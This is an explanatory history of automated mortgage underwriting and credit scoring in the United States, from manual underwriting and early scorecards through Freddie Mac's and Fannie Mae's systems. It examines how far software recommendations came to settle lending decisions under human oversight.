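# Automated mortgage underwriting and credit scoring as a precedent for machine decision autonomy

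## How a mortgage is approved, and what it means for a machine to decide

Mortgage underwriting means judging how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and deciding whether to lend and on what terms. In the United States in 1990, people did this by checking paper files against written guidelines. During the 1990s, lenders brought in credit scores and automated underwriting systems to help them. A credit score is a number computed from a person's credit record that ranks their risk of missing payments. An automated underwriting system is software that takes in a whole loan application and returns a recommendation such as "accept" or "refer". Within about a decade, the software's recommendation settled most applications, although people remained formally responsible for each loan. Because this change happened in one of the most heavily regulated parts of finance and is well documented, it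 is a useful precedent for considering how much other machines might come to decide.

### From the borrower to the investor

A hypothetical couple wants to buy a $120,000 house. They have $12,000 for a down payment and apply to borrow the other $108,000, so their loan-to-value ratio, the loan amount divided by the home's value, is 90 percent. The lender collects their pay records, bank statements and credit reports, orders an appraisal of the house, and then approves or refuses the loan.

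The lender often sells the loan soon after making it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy most standard US mortgages and set the terms on which they buy. They keep some of these loans and securitize others, which means pooling them and selling investors claims on the pool's payments. According to *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009), the companies promise investors timely payment of interest and principal, and in return charge about 20 basis points (0.2 percent) a year on the remaining principal. On the couple's loan, that is roughly $216 in the first year.

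If one of the couple loses a job but the house is still worth more than the debt, they can sell it and repay. Default usually takes both a shock to the household and a house worth less than the mortgage. When both happen, the couple lose their home and their $12,000. Lenders generally require mortgage insurance when the down payment is under 20 percent, so an insurer covers the next part of the loss, up to a limit. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac absorbs the rest because it gave the investors a guarantee. The firm that approved the loan may lose nothing. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, a 1996 article by Avery, Bostic and other Federal Reserve economists, reports that another party shared or took over the credit risk on nearly three-fourths of the home purchase loans made in 1994.

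A lender can remain liable for a loan after selling it. The lender makes representations and warranties, which are promises to the buyer about the loan's quality, such as that the stated income is true or that the file meets the buyer's guidelines. If the promises prove false, the lender may have to buy the loan back. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen note in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made more repurchase requests after house prices fell in the 2000s, and that lenders then followed the two companies' policies more carefully. The incentive is peculiar because it penalizes lenders for departing from the guidelines, but a lender that followed them all owes nothing if the borrowers have bad luck and default.

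Lenders that keep their loans, known as portfolio lenders, bear any losses themselves. They also tend to be local, so they may know things about a borrower that don't appear on a form. Economists call this soft information, and it includes impressions an outsider cannot check, such as a loan officer's sense of someone's job security. Hard information, such as a credit score or a bank balance, can be passed along with the loan to a distant buyer. Lending relies more on hard information as the chain from borrower to investor gets longer.

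### Manual underwriting around 1990

In manual underwriting, an underwriter reviews the loan file and applies written guidelines and judgment. Underwriters sort the material into "three Cs", credit, capacity and collateral, according to a history of the practice from Duke University. The main measure of capacity was the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly gross income. The normal limits were 28 percent for the housing payment alone and 36 percent for housing and other regular debts combined. If the invented couple earn $3,500 a month and would pay $900 a month for the house, their housing ratio is about 26 percent, which is within the limit. If they also pay $400 a month on a car loan and credit cards, their total ratio is about 37 percent, which is over the 36 percent limit.

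Whether missing a cutoff led to rejection depended on the underwriter. The industry spoke of "knockout rules", which, taken literally, meant that one missed cutoff was enough to reject an application. But lenders also let strengths offset weaknesses, so very stable earnings and a spotless credit history could excuse a high ratio. Lenders must have relied much more on the second approach. In a study of Boston home purchase applications that Avery and colleagues cite, more than 80 percent of applicants seemed to have a blemished credit history or to miss some other standard. A lender that enforced every cutoff would have rejected most of them, so the typical application required an underwriter's judgment.

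Even underwriters found it hard to explain how they exercised that judgment. Foote and colleagues quote engineers who tried to reproduce it in software in the early 1990s, who called the process "intuitive rather than scientific" and reported that it took years to learn. Lenders also interpreted the same guidelines differently, so one firm might grade a loan A-minus and another might grade it B.

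Underwriters also had few failures to learn from, because defaults are rare. Of a large set of loans made between 1975 and 1983 and bought by Freddie Mac, about 2.2 percent had defaulted by the end of 1992. An underwriter who approved a thousand such loans would have seen about 22 defaults, spread over a decade or more and across many combinations of income, savings and past credit problems. That is too few to work out how large a down payment makes up for a given number of late bills.

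### How a scorecard works

A scorecard replaces that weighing-up with a statistical formula that adds up points for each fact about an applicant and compares the total with a cutoff. To build one, an analyst samples past loans old enough to show how they turned out and labels each "good" or "bad". These labels are partly a matter of choice. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, found that a bad account might mean one missed payment at one firm and three months of not paying at another.

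The analyst then looks through what the lender knew on the day of the application for facts that separate the goods from the bads. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual procedure. A traditional rule of thumb is to use at least 1,500 bads. The analyst divides continuous quantities into ranges, tests hundreds of candidate characteristics, and typically keeps eight to fifteen. The analyst also leaves part of the sample out of the fitting and uses those loans to check the formula.

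The usual statistical tool is logistic regression, which works with odds. If 20 loans of some kind go well for each one that goes badly, the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, and the chance of a bad loan is 1 in 21. The regression treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum with one term per characteristic:

log(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Adding the logarithms multiplies the odds, so each fact raises or lowers the odds by a fixed factor, regardless of what else is in the file. The analyst then rescales the terms into whole numbers to get the points.

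Here is a miniature scorecard in which every number is invented.

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | none 60; one 30; two or more 10 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | under 50% 35; 50–90% 25; over 90% 5 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 80% or less 45; over 80% to 90% 30; over 90% 15 |
| Debt-to-income ratio, all debts | 36% or less 25; over 36% 15 |

On this scale, a total of 100 means the odds that a loan will be good are 10 to 1, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. Suppose a good loan earns the lender $1,000 and a bad one costs it $20,000. The lender breaks even at 20 good loans for each bad one, which corresponds to a total of 120, so management sets the cutoff there.

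The couple have no late payments and use 60 percent of their card limits. They score 60 + 25 + 30 + 15 = 130 points, or odds of about 28 to 1, and the lender accepts them. A neighbor applies with the same down payment and card use, a comfortable debt-to-income ratio of 30 percent, and one late payment last year. The neighbor scores 30 + 25 + 30 + 25 = 110, or about 14 to 1, and the lender declines. The debt-to-income cutoff alone would have rejected the couple and accepted the neighbor. On the scorecard, an applicant who misses that cutoff gets ten fewer points and can make them up with other strengths.

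The odds describe groups, so of every fifteen applicants who score 110, about fourteen would have repaid, but the lender rejects all fifteen. The scores of good and bad borrowers overlap on any real scale, so every cutoff rejects some people who would have repaid and accepts some who will not. A better formula reduces this overlap but doesn't eliminate it. Statistics alone can't determine the cutoff, because the lender has to make a business decision about how much loss to accept.

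### From printed cards to the FICO score

The first commercial scorecards were physical cards. William Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. In the story that Poon collected from former staff, they wrote to fifty of the country's leading consumer lenders, and only American Investment, a St. Louis finance company, answered. Its first scorecards were in place by 1958. Clerks in small-town offices had to use them without calculators or knowledge of statistics, so the designers limited the task to looking up answers in a printed table, writing down the numbers and adding them. By 1960 Fair, Isaac had a system for American Investment's 800 offices.

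Each scorecard fitted only one lender's customers, so a person had no single score. The same applicant could be a good risk on one lender's scorecard and a poor risk on another's. To collect the data, analysts traveled to loan offices and photographed handwritten ledger cards. Women working at home then turned the pictures into codes for punch cards, for a few cents a file.

Credit cards made it too expensive for a loan officer to review every application, because card issuers make huge numbers of small loans and expect a thin return on each. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, dates its first application-processing software to 1972 (FICO, 2026). By the end of that decade, most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used scoring. Around 1980, Fair Isaac began to build scorecards purely from the files of credit bureaus, the firms that collect repayment records from many lenders.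 Banks used these scorecards to decide who would be mailed card offers, including people who had never applied for anything.

From there it was a short step to running one generic formula inside each bureau and selling lenders the resulting score. The Federal Reserve traces the first widely available generic scores to the late 1980s, starting with a bankruptcy score that a rival of FICO introduced in 1987. The FICO score followed in 1989 and reached all three national bureaus in 1991. FICO acknowledges that its score was not the only one sold at all three, but it was the first with a common design across them.

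The most commonly used version of the credit score runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any account, typically over the next 18 to 24 months. It leaves out income and occupation, which the bureaus could not reliably collect, and it includes nothing about the house. For a mortgage, the score could stand in for only one of the three Cs, so judging the whole application required a larger formula that included it.

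### When an aid becomes the decider

A lender can treat a scorecard's total as advice or as the decision, and the total is calculated the same way in both cases. A system is a de facto decider when its recommendation settles the outcome in nearly all cases, even though a human is formally responsible. Four tests help to determine whether a given system advises or decides, and they concern the arrangements around the software more than the software itself.

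The easiest aspect of machine autonomy to measure is the share of cases that close without human review. In the mid-1990s the mortgage insurer MGIC reported that its automated system approved about 30 percent of the applications it received and passed the rest to underwriters. But the share depends on what counts as review. Avery and colleagues describe "streamlined" underwriting for low-risk applicants, in which staff mainly verified the reported facts and evaluated the collateral. Because staff rarely reconsidered whether the applicant was a good risk, the credit decision in these cases should be counted as automated.

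When people review the system's recommendation, the override rate measures how often they depart from it, either by approving an applicant below the cutoff or by refusing one above it. Under Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guidance, examiners expect managers to review how overridden loans perform (FDIC, 2024). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has warned them that excessive overrides can undermine a scoring model (OCC, 1997). A rate near zero is therefore ambiguous. Reviewers may agree with the system, or they may avoid exceptions because they have learned that regulators applying fair-lending laws are wary of them.

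A separate question is who has the authority to approve or refuse a loan alone. MGIC's system could approve a loan by itself but could not refuse one. Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released in 1995, began with a similar asymmetry. They either marked a loan as clearly eligible for sale or left the lender to show compensating factors. Formally, this reserves every refusal for a human, but a "refer" result amounts to a refusal when no underwriter has the time or inclination to review the file.

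The burden of disagreeing with the system probably deserves the most weight of the four. An underwriter who agrees with an "accept" only has to sign. One who approves a "refer" has to assemble the case for it, and the lender then stands behind a judgment that the loan's buyer may dispute under the representations and warranties. Turning down an "accept" loses the lender a customer. When the burden of disagreeing is light, a low override rate is decent evidence that reviewers think the system is right, but when it is heavy, the rate is very weak evidence of what they think.

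All of this concerns case-level oversight, in which a human reviews an individual decision before it takes effect. People can also exercise system-level oversight by testing the decision system, setting its limits, auditing samples of its decisions and assigning liability. The printed cards of 1958 had already separated the two. Managers set the cutoff for everyone in advance, and a clerk who followed the card only had to add. Even without a computer, this moved judgment about individual borrowers from clerks at the counter to managers at headquarters.

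FDIC examiners mostly look at the system level, checking that managers understand their models, validate them regularly and act when performance deteriorates. A bank that compares predicted with actual defaults across 50,000 loans can discover that a formula no longer predicts well, which an underwriter who remembered 22 failures could not. Reading files one at a time catches other errors. The Federal Reserve observed that a loan officer's individual attention offers a chance to notice inaccuracies in a credit report that scoring does not. If a stranger's unpaid debt appears in the couple's record, the model can pass every validation and still give them the wrong answer.

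## 1990 to 1995: statistical models are tested against human underwriters

In the early 1990s, a firm could build mortgage underwriting software in two ways. It could build an expert system by interviewing experienced underwriters and programming a computer to reason as they did. Or it could build a statistical model by using the records of old loans to work out which facts went with default, as Fair, Isaac had done for consumer credit. The measure of success was agreement with underwriters for an expert system, but repayment by the borrowers it favored for a statistical model. By about 1995, people in the industry had begun to distrust expert systems. A test that Freddie Mac ran on its own loans later supported that distrust, because the underwriters who reviewed the loans were hardly better than chance at telling which would fail.

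### Software that copies underwriters

The engineers who found underwriting "intuitive rather than scientific" were building an expert system for Countrywide, a large independent mortgage company. Countrywide was growing quickly and wanted to process loans more efficiently, according to American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*, and it began developing the software with IBM. The system, called CLUES, went into operation in February 1993. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) describes how CLUES applies rules to selected facts from the application, the credit report and the appraisal. An invented example is a rule that accepts a debt-to-income ratio over 36 percent if the down payment is at least 20 percent and the applicant has held the same job for five years.

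CLUES could approve a loan or send it to an underwriter. Countrywide funded the loans CLUES approved without human review. By early 1995 the system was processing more than 8,500 loans a month for over 300 branches, and *Artificial intelligence at Countrywide* (Stobie and Winner, 1996) reports a volume of 600 a day. Countrywide was still using CLUES in the years before the mortgage crisis.

GE's mortgage insurance company built a more elaborate system called GENIUS, which its designers, Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, described in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (1995). They divided the underwriting decision into a hierarchy of smaller questions. They had first considered listing every possible application with the right answer beside it, but estimated that, with about a hundred facts per application, the list would need around 10²⁴ entries. One of the smaller questions, about the applicant's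 assets, drew on facts such as the applicant's equity and the number of months of payments held in reserve. Experts graded a sample of the possible combinations of inputs, typically 5 to 10 percent, and an algorithm found numerical weights that reproduced the grades. The grade for assets then became an input to the next question up. At the top of the hierarchy, GENIUS recommended approval, a minor review, an in-depth review or a refusal.

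GENIUS processed about 800,000 applications in its first two years. As evidence of its quality, Golibersuch and colleagues report that in the first month practicing underwriters agreed with 98 percent of its recommendations to approve. That figure does not measure defaults. It would be just as high if GE's underwriters were poor judges of risk, as long as the software reproduced their decisions.

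The expert-system approach ended because its builders had set out to reproduce manual underwriting, with little thought to whether the underwriters' way of thinking was the best one. Underwriters saw so few defaults that there was little reason to expect it was. An industry specialist quoted by Foote and colleagues conceded that expert systems had made underwriting faster and more consistent, but wrote that "by 1995 their accuracy was seriously questioned".

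Fannie Mae had been a leader in expert systems, and early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated its existing guidelines. Its officials then concluded that the software also had to use results from models of default. *Desktop Underwriter*, a 1997 conference paper by McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, describes a system that applied both rules of thumb and statistics.

### Software that predicts default

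Many lenders doubted that credit scores, which worked for credit cards, would work as well for mortgages. A mortgage is secured by a house, and they thought this made the borrower's bill-paying habits much less relevant. Academic theory supported this view. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists who studied mortgage default worked mainly on a model that treats default as a financial option. In this model, a borrower gives up the house when its value falls far enough below the debt, whatever the borrower's other circumstances. Even losing a job doesn't matter, because the model assumes that anyone can borrow cheaply to get through a bad period. If the model were right, a credit score would be useless for predicting who defaults.

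Foote and colleagues note that borrowers typically go further underwater without defaulting than most versions of the option model imply they should. Those versions imply that people should default once they owe about 10 to 25 percent more than the house is worth. Many of those who do default have had a misfortune and lacked the savings to keep paying, and a credit score gives some indication of who is in that position.

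Loan records showed that the size of the down payment and the borrower's credit history were both useful for predicting which loans would fail. Avery and colleagues report that, among Freddie Mac loans from 1975 to 1983, 6.2 percent of those with loan-to-value ratios of 91 to 95 percent defaulted, compared with 1.1 percent of those with ratios of 71 to 80 percent. Freddie Mac's modelers found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as borrowers with scores above 660.

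The debt-to-income ratio, by contrast, was a weak predictor once the modelers took other facts into account, even though the best-known cutoffs in manual underwriting were limits on that ratio. The ratio predicted little because a low one protects a household only against small financial shocks. If a household's pay stops altogether, it is in trouble whether its payments used to take 30 percent of its income or 40 percent.

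PMI, the country's third-largest mortgage insurer, offered lenders a mortgage-scoring system called AURA. It used the statistical scoring that GE's designers had considered and rejected for GENIUS. They argued that a score leaves little room for mitigating circumstances, gives no explanation beyond a number, and relies on past data, so it cannot account for an expected change in the economy. The complaint about explanations was the easiest to meet. American Banker's *Big Nonprofit Securitizer To Use PMI System for Underwriting and* reports that AURA listed its reasons when it turned an application down, and that a network of nonprofit lenders planned to use them in counseling rejected borrowers. American Banker's *In Brief* describes a later upgrade that let lenders add data about the local economy. This didn't remove the reliance on past data, because any formula fitted to old loans depends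 on new borrowers and house prices behaving much like the old ones.

Despite its earlier reservations, GE said while mortgage scoring was still new that it planned to use the technique for its own insurance underwriting the following year, according to American Banker's *United Guaranty Corp. Launches Credit Scoring Service for Jumbos*.

### The Gold Measure Worksheet

Freddie Mac turned its findings about default into a one-page scorecard, the Gold Measure Worksheet, which took a few minutes to fill in. It designed the worksheet for Affordable Gold, a lending program it had started in 1992. The program accepted smaller down payments than usual and raised the normal debt-to-income limits from 28 and 36 percent to 33 and 38 percent. The underwriter added up "risk units" for each fact about the loan, and a loan met Freddie Mac's standards if it had 15 units or fewer.

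Foote and colleagues scored three hypothetical loans on the worksheet. The number after each fact is its contribution in risk units.

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO score | over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | over 790: −16 |
| Debt-to-income ratio, all debts | over 50.5%: +30 | below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Months of payments in reserve | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
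| Interest rate | fixed: 0 | fixed: 0 | adjustable: +6 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Result (limit 15) | accept | reject | accept |

Loans A and B have the same down payment, reserves and type of interest rate. The borrower on Loan A will spend more than half of the household's income on debt, far above any traditional limit, and the worksheet adds 30 units for this. A FICO score above 790 subtracts 16, and the loan passes by one unit. The borrower on Loan B has a debt-to-income ratio that would have satisfied even a strict underwriter, but a score of 640 adds 17 units and nothing offsets them. An underwriter who enforced the traditional limit would have accepted B and rejected A.

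The difference between a credit score of 640 and one above 790 is 33 units, more than the 30 units between the lowest and highest debt-to-income ratios in the table. The ratio still matters, particularly above 50.5 percent, where the penalty grows by another 12 units, but a good enough credit record can make up for it.

Loan C is more troubling. The borrower has put down almost nothing, will spend half of the household's income on debt and has an interest rate that can rise. The high credit score and five months of reserves bring the total to exactly 15, so the loan passes. Because the worksheet only adds, a weakness counts the same whatever else is wrong with the loan. Lenders had long worried about "layering" several risks in one loan, and Freddie Mac's data justified the worry. Among the loans it bought in early 1994, those with a low credit score and a high loan-to-value ratio went into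 foreclosure almost 50 times as often as those with a high score and a low ratio. A loan with that risky combination would have easily failed the worksheet, but Loan C passes because of its one great strength, the credit score.

### A thousand loans, judged twice

Sometime after 1994, Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 Affordable Gold loans from a major lender, and its quality-control staff then found that the loans' risk characteristics fell outside its guidelines. *A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape* (Straka 2000), summarized by Foote and colleagues, describes how Freddie Mac scored a sample of 700 of the loans on the Gold Measure Worksheet in a few hours. About half came out as "investment quality", meaning good enough for Freddie Mac to buy. Human underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 loans. They also judged about half to be investment quality, but it was a substantially different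 half.

Freddie Mac then followed the loans through their first three years. Loans that the worksheet had rejected went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those it had accepted, and fell 30 days behind at nine times the rate. Loans that the underwriters had rejected performed almost exactly like those they had approved. Straka concluded that six months of review had done "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

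*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compares the underwriters with two versions of Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector on the same set of loans. Each figure is the share of a group's loans that fell 90 days behind, divided by the share for the whole set, so 1 is average. The figures for loans the models rejected are approximate because they are calculated here from the other columns.

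| | Share of loans accepted | Relative delinquency, accepted loans | Relative delinquency, rejected loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 1995 model | 44.8% | about 0.2 | about 1.6 |
| 2000 model | over 87% | 0.70 | about 3 |

The loans the underwriters accepted did slightly worse than the ones they rejected. The 1995 model accepted somewhat fewer loans than the underwriters, and the loans it accepted went bad at about one-fifth of the average rate.

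The model and the underwriters also disagreed on almost half the loans. Of all the loans, 20.8 percent were accepted by the model but rejected by the underwriters, and 27.5 percent were the reverse. They agreed on the other 52 percent or so, and would have agreed on about 50 percent if each had accepted its actual share of loans at random. Both were assessing the risk of the same loans, so one would expect more agreement than this even if one of them was much better at the job.

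The 2000 model's results are harder to interpret because Freddie Mac had also moved the cutoff. The model accepted far more loans than the underwriters had, and those loans still performed better than the underwriters' choices. But if it accepted nearly everything that the 1995 model had, then the loans it added went bad at roughly 1.2 times the average rate, which made them a worse group than the underwriters' choices. Gates and colleagues explain that Freddie Mac raised its acceptance rates as the tool became more accurate and the company grew more confident in it. Freddie Mac largely used the added accuracy to approve more borrowers rather than to reduce its losses.

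### Weaknesses in the evidence

This comparison is among the best evidence that statistical models beat human underwriters, but it has several weaknesses. Freddie Mac's staff produced it and published it when the company had a commercial interest in persuading lenders to use Loan Prospector. The loans came from one lender and one program, and the lender had apparently been careless about Freddie Mac's guidelines. Straka, still a strong advocate of scoring, acknowledges in *Where Business Models Worked, and Didn’t, and Are Most Needed Now* (2012) that modelers have usually neglected to test their models on different types of borrower.

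The 2000 model had another advantage, because by the time Freddie Mac calibrated it, the company could see how loans from the mid-1990s, possibly including these, had turned out. The worksheet result is more convincing because Freddie Mac scored the loans before it observed the defaults.

A more serious problem is that the lender had already approved every loan in the set. If underwriters are good at recognizing hopeless applications, the lender's underwriters would have rejected those applications, leaving Freddie Mac's reviewers no chance to show the same skill. The reviewers were looking for problems that people with similar training had already missed or excused. This probably affected the worksheet less. If the lender had not used credit scores to approve the loans, its borrowers' scores would still have varied widely, and the worksheet could use those differences. A fairer test would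 have included the rejected applicants, or assigned applications to people and software at random, as some later experiments on lending did.

It's also unclear whether the underwriters did worse because of their own judgment or because of the rules they applied. Freddie Mac asked them to decide whether each loan met its standards, which is a different task from predicting default. An underwriter who faithfully applied the debt-to-income limits would have been sorting loans by a ratio that hardly predicts default. Software that applied the same limits would have done no better, which was the problem with expert systems.

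The sample size matters more for the underwriters' result than for the model's. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 loans fell 90 days behind. The underwriters' relative rates would then mean about 27 bad loans among those they accepted and 23 among those they rejected. Chance could produce this split even if the loans they accepted were really a quarter safer. For the 1995 model, the split would be about 5 to 45, which chance could not plausibly explain. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the model ranked these loans better than the underwriters did, but much weaker evidence that the underwriters had no skill at all.

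Data from outside Freddie Mac support the claim that credit scores rank borrowers by risk. Avery and colleagues obtained records from Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, covering nearly all the loans at three of the country's largest lenders. They used Equifax's own mortgage score and checked loans that were up to date in September 1994 again a year later. Among 109,433 recent fixed-rate loans without government backing, 4.4 percent of borrowers in the lowest score band had been at least 30 days late, compared with 1.7 percent in the middle band and 0.2 percent in the top band.

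Even so, more than 95 percent of the borrowers in the lowest band had paid on time throughout the year. The top band contained 61 percent of the late payers because it contained nearly all the borrowers. The score separated groups very well, but a lender that refused everyone in the lowest band would have turned away more than twenty punctual borrowers for each late payer and avoided only about a sixth of the late payers.

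### The letter of July 1995

Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector and told its lenders to use credit scores before it had the full results of its comparison. The loans needed about three years to show how they would perform, so those results could not have been available before about 1997. The company already had good evidence that scores predicted default, but it did not yet have the comparison's evidence that they did better than underwriters.

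Freddie Mac gave the instruction about scores in a letter of July 11, 1995, from Michael Stamper, its executive vice president for risk management, to the chief executives and credit officers of every firm that sold it loans or serviced them. *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's Key Role in Subprime Lending* (Pinto 2008) includes a copy. Stamper wrote that Freddie Mac had studied the performance of hundreds of thousands of loans and found a strong correlation between default and two kinds of score, the FICO score and a rival bankruptcy score. According to Poon, Freddie Mac wanted every lender to screen credit risk in the same way, and the FICO score, although designed for consumer credit, was already on sale.

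The letter divided borrowers into three bands by FICO score. For scores above 660, the underwriter should do a "basic" review to confirm that the credit record was complete and consistent with the application. For scores from 620 to 660, the review should be "comprehensive" and cover every aspect of the credit history. For scores below 620, it should be "cautious", and the underwriter should assume that the borrower was not willing enough to repay unless there were extenuating circumstances. The letter also allowed lenders to treat a score of 720 or higher as a reason to accept a somewhat high debt-to-income ratio, once an underwriter had confirmed that the borrower's credit was excellent.

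In each band, the score determined how closely an underwriter should review the file, but the underwriter still made the decision. Stamper emphasized that no score meant an individual would default, and reminded lenders that they remained responsible for underwriting the whole file. In the examples attached to the letter, human judgment overrides the score in both directions. "Bob" has a score of 602 and a history of late payments, but these date from a period of unstable sales commissions and three months of unemployment. He now has a salaried job and has paid everything on time for 18 months, so the lender may approve him. "Kim" has a score of 730 and qualifies easily. In a second version of her case, her credit report is missing a mortgage and a car loan. The underwriter learns from her credit union that she has twice been 60 days late on the mortgage and has had the car repossessed. The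 lender should refuse her, even though her score is still 730.

This was case-level oversight with a sensible division of labor. Underwriters spent more of their time on the files the score marked as riskiest, and they looked for facts the score had missed. But the same letter made it more burdensome for lenders to use that judgment in a borrower's favor. Freddie Mac announced that it would begin using credit scores in choosing which loans to audit, and that lenders should expect it to audit a higher proportion of their low-score loans. A lender that approved Bob needed documents to support his whole story and was more likely to have to defend the decision later, while a lender that turned him away lost one customer and left Freddie Mac with nothing to audit.

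Fannie Mae sent its lenders a similar letter that October, with the same dividing lines at 620 and 660. The risk of default rises gradually as scores fall, with no jump at 620, but thousands of lenders now had the same number from both of the main buyers of their loans. Avery and colleagues used 620 as their example of a cutoff when they explained credit scoring in the *Federal Reserve Bulletin* in July 1996.

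## 1995 to 2001: the software's recommendation becomes the decision

In a July 1995 letter, Freddie Mac used credit scores to set how closely an underwriter should read a file. Its new software, Loan Prospector, could make that reading unnecessary. A lender entered the whole application and learned within minutes whether Freddie Mac would buy the loan. Formally, this only told the lender what one possible buyer would do. But by 2001, about 60 percent of the loans Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae bought had gone through one of their two systems, and many lenders reserved their underwriters for applications the software had not accepted.

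### What an "accept" settled

Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution" for most loans without government backing, and "accept" or "refer" for loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration or the Department of Veterans Affairs. Foote and colleagues explain that Freddie Mac would buy an accepted loan without analyzing it further. A "caution" or "refer" meant more work for the lender, since the loan could then qualify only after manual underwriting (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, 2025, revised 2026).

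The invented couple from the first section have debts that take 37 percent of their income, just above the 36 percent limit in the written guidelines. To approve their loan under those guidelines, an underwriter has to find compensating strengths and record them in the file. If Loan Prospector returns "accept", nobody has to make that argument. If it returns "caution", the underwriter still has to make it, and now has to justify the loan despite the result from Freddie Mac's own model. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* quotes one mortgage company president who put the wait for an answer at four minutes.

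Lenders turned this advice into a decision by the way they organized their work. Some told the trade press that they ran every application through one of the systems, including those for loans they meant to keep or sell elsewhere, and underwrote by hand only those it did not accept. Most of the industry already treated the two companies' guidelines as the general standard, so an "accept" served to certify that a loan was prime. A lender with this routine had decided in advance to follow every "accept". Even if its underwriters had the authority to overrule one, they had no opportunity to do so because they never received the file.

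The software also reduced some of the checking staff still did. Fannie Mae's vice president of technology marketing told American Banker that between a fifth and a quarter of its new loans needed only verbal confirmation of the borrower's job. The older method required a pay stub or tax form for every loan.

Although Freddie Mac promised to buy a loan that received an "accept", the result gave the lender only limited protection from its representations and warranties. Freddie Mac's model assessed the borrower using figures that the lender supplied, and the lender remained responsible for them. If the couple had invented half their income, the "accept" did not protect the lender. Until 2013, warranties about credit underwriting and about the eligibility of the borrower and property ordinarily lasted for the life of the loan, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Rejects Inspector General’s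 Call* (2014). Even under the more generous later rules, Fannie Mae tells lenders that relief from warranties does not end their responsibility for underwriting. Freddie Mac's *Tips to Confirm Representation and Warranty Relief through Loan Selling Advisor* requires a separate "eligible" result, as well as the "accept", for relief on the property.

In the 1990s, an "accept" probably protected lenders in practice by leaving less to dispute. Freddie Mac had made the credit judgment itself, so any dispute was more likely to be about whether the lender had entered the facts correctly. Lenders therefore had a reason to focus on accurate data and not second-guess the credit judgment.

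### The cases left to people

Loan Prospector left the decision to refuse a loan to the lender. Freddie Mac said that most applications were rated acceptable and that it returned the rest for closer review, with guidance on how to improve them. Underwriters could still approve a borrower whose risk the model had overestimated, but they usually did not catch one it had wrongly accepted.

How quickly lenders refused applicants gives some indication of how thorough this second look was. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first users of Loan Prospector with similar lenders that had neither system. After adoption, the time from application to refusal fell by about 11 days relative to the other lenders. It fell by about six days among the first users of Desktop Underwriter. Refusals should have become slower if a "caution" had usually led to a long, sympathetic review, so some lenders might in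 practice have been treating the result as a refusal.

A more favorable explanation is that underwriters reached the difficult files sooner because they no longer had to read the easy ones. The first users of Loan Prospector also began to refuse a smaller share of applicants than the first users of Desktop Underwriter did. The applicants they still refused may have been more obvious cases, which take less time. The figures don't record what an underwriter did with each "caution", so they can't separate these possibilities.

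Data from 2018 and 2019, when lenders had to report the software's result, show that people still departed from it in both directions. Loans that lenders made although the software had not approved them took about six days longer to close than loans underwritten without the software, probably because they went through a second underwriting process. Lenders also refused some applicants whom the software had approved, and these refusals took especially long. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that the reasons for such refusals tend to come up late in the process, as a low appraisal would. They warn that lenders choose which applications to put through the software, so these differences are not estimates of its effect.

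The group of loans left to underwriters also shrank, partly because of the underwriters' own work. A model can learn how risky loans perform only if some are made. When an underwriter approved a "caution" and Freddie Mac bought the loan, the company could record how that kind of borrower repaid. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Freddie’s LP Policy Change Enables More Prime Loans* reports that Freddie Mac used its experience with "cautioned" loans to identify the better risks among them, then changed Loan Prospector so that lenders could approve more loans as prime. Tricia McClung, the vice president in charge of the system, said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Deepening Experience Leads Freddie to Give the Green Light* that "we are able to tell upfront what loans will have less credit risk". Those loans could now receive an "accept" instead of a "caution".

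This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but the records covered only the "cautioned" borrowers whom underwriters had chosen to approve, perhaps for reasons missing from the data, such as a convincing account of a past illness. If the model then accepted everyone who looked the same on paper, it would accept people whom an underwriter would have turned away. Freddie Mac's 2000 model accepted nearly twice as many of the Affordable Gold loans as its 1995 model had, which left far fewer for underwriters to review.

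Fannie Mae also changed its "refer" category. According to a passage reproduced on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2009), a new version of Desktop Underwriter sorted loans it would once have sent to manual underwriting into four risk classes, three of them for potential subprime loans. But Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* reported in the mid-2000s that lenders typically still underwrote loans to the riskiest subprime borrowers by hand.

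MGIC, the largest private mortgage insurer, which shared the losses, partly blamed the two systems for rising delinquencies in its traditional business, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Underwriting Blamed for Weakening Credit Performance, Called Intrusive*. MGIC had an automated system of its own, so it was objecting to the fact that two other companies' models now determined which loans it insured, rather than to software as such.

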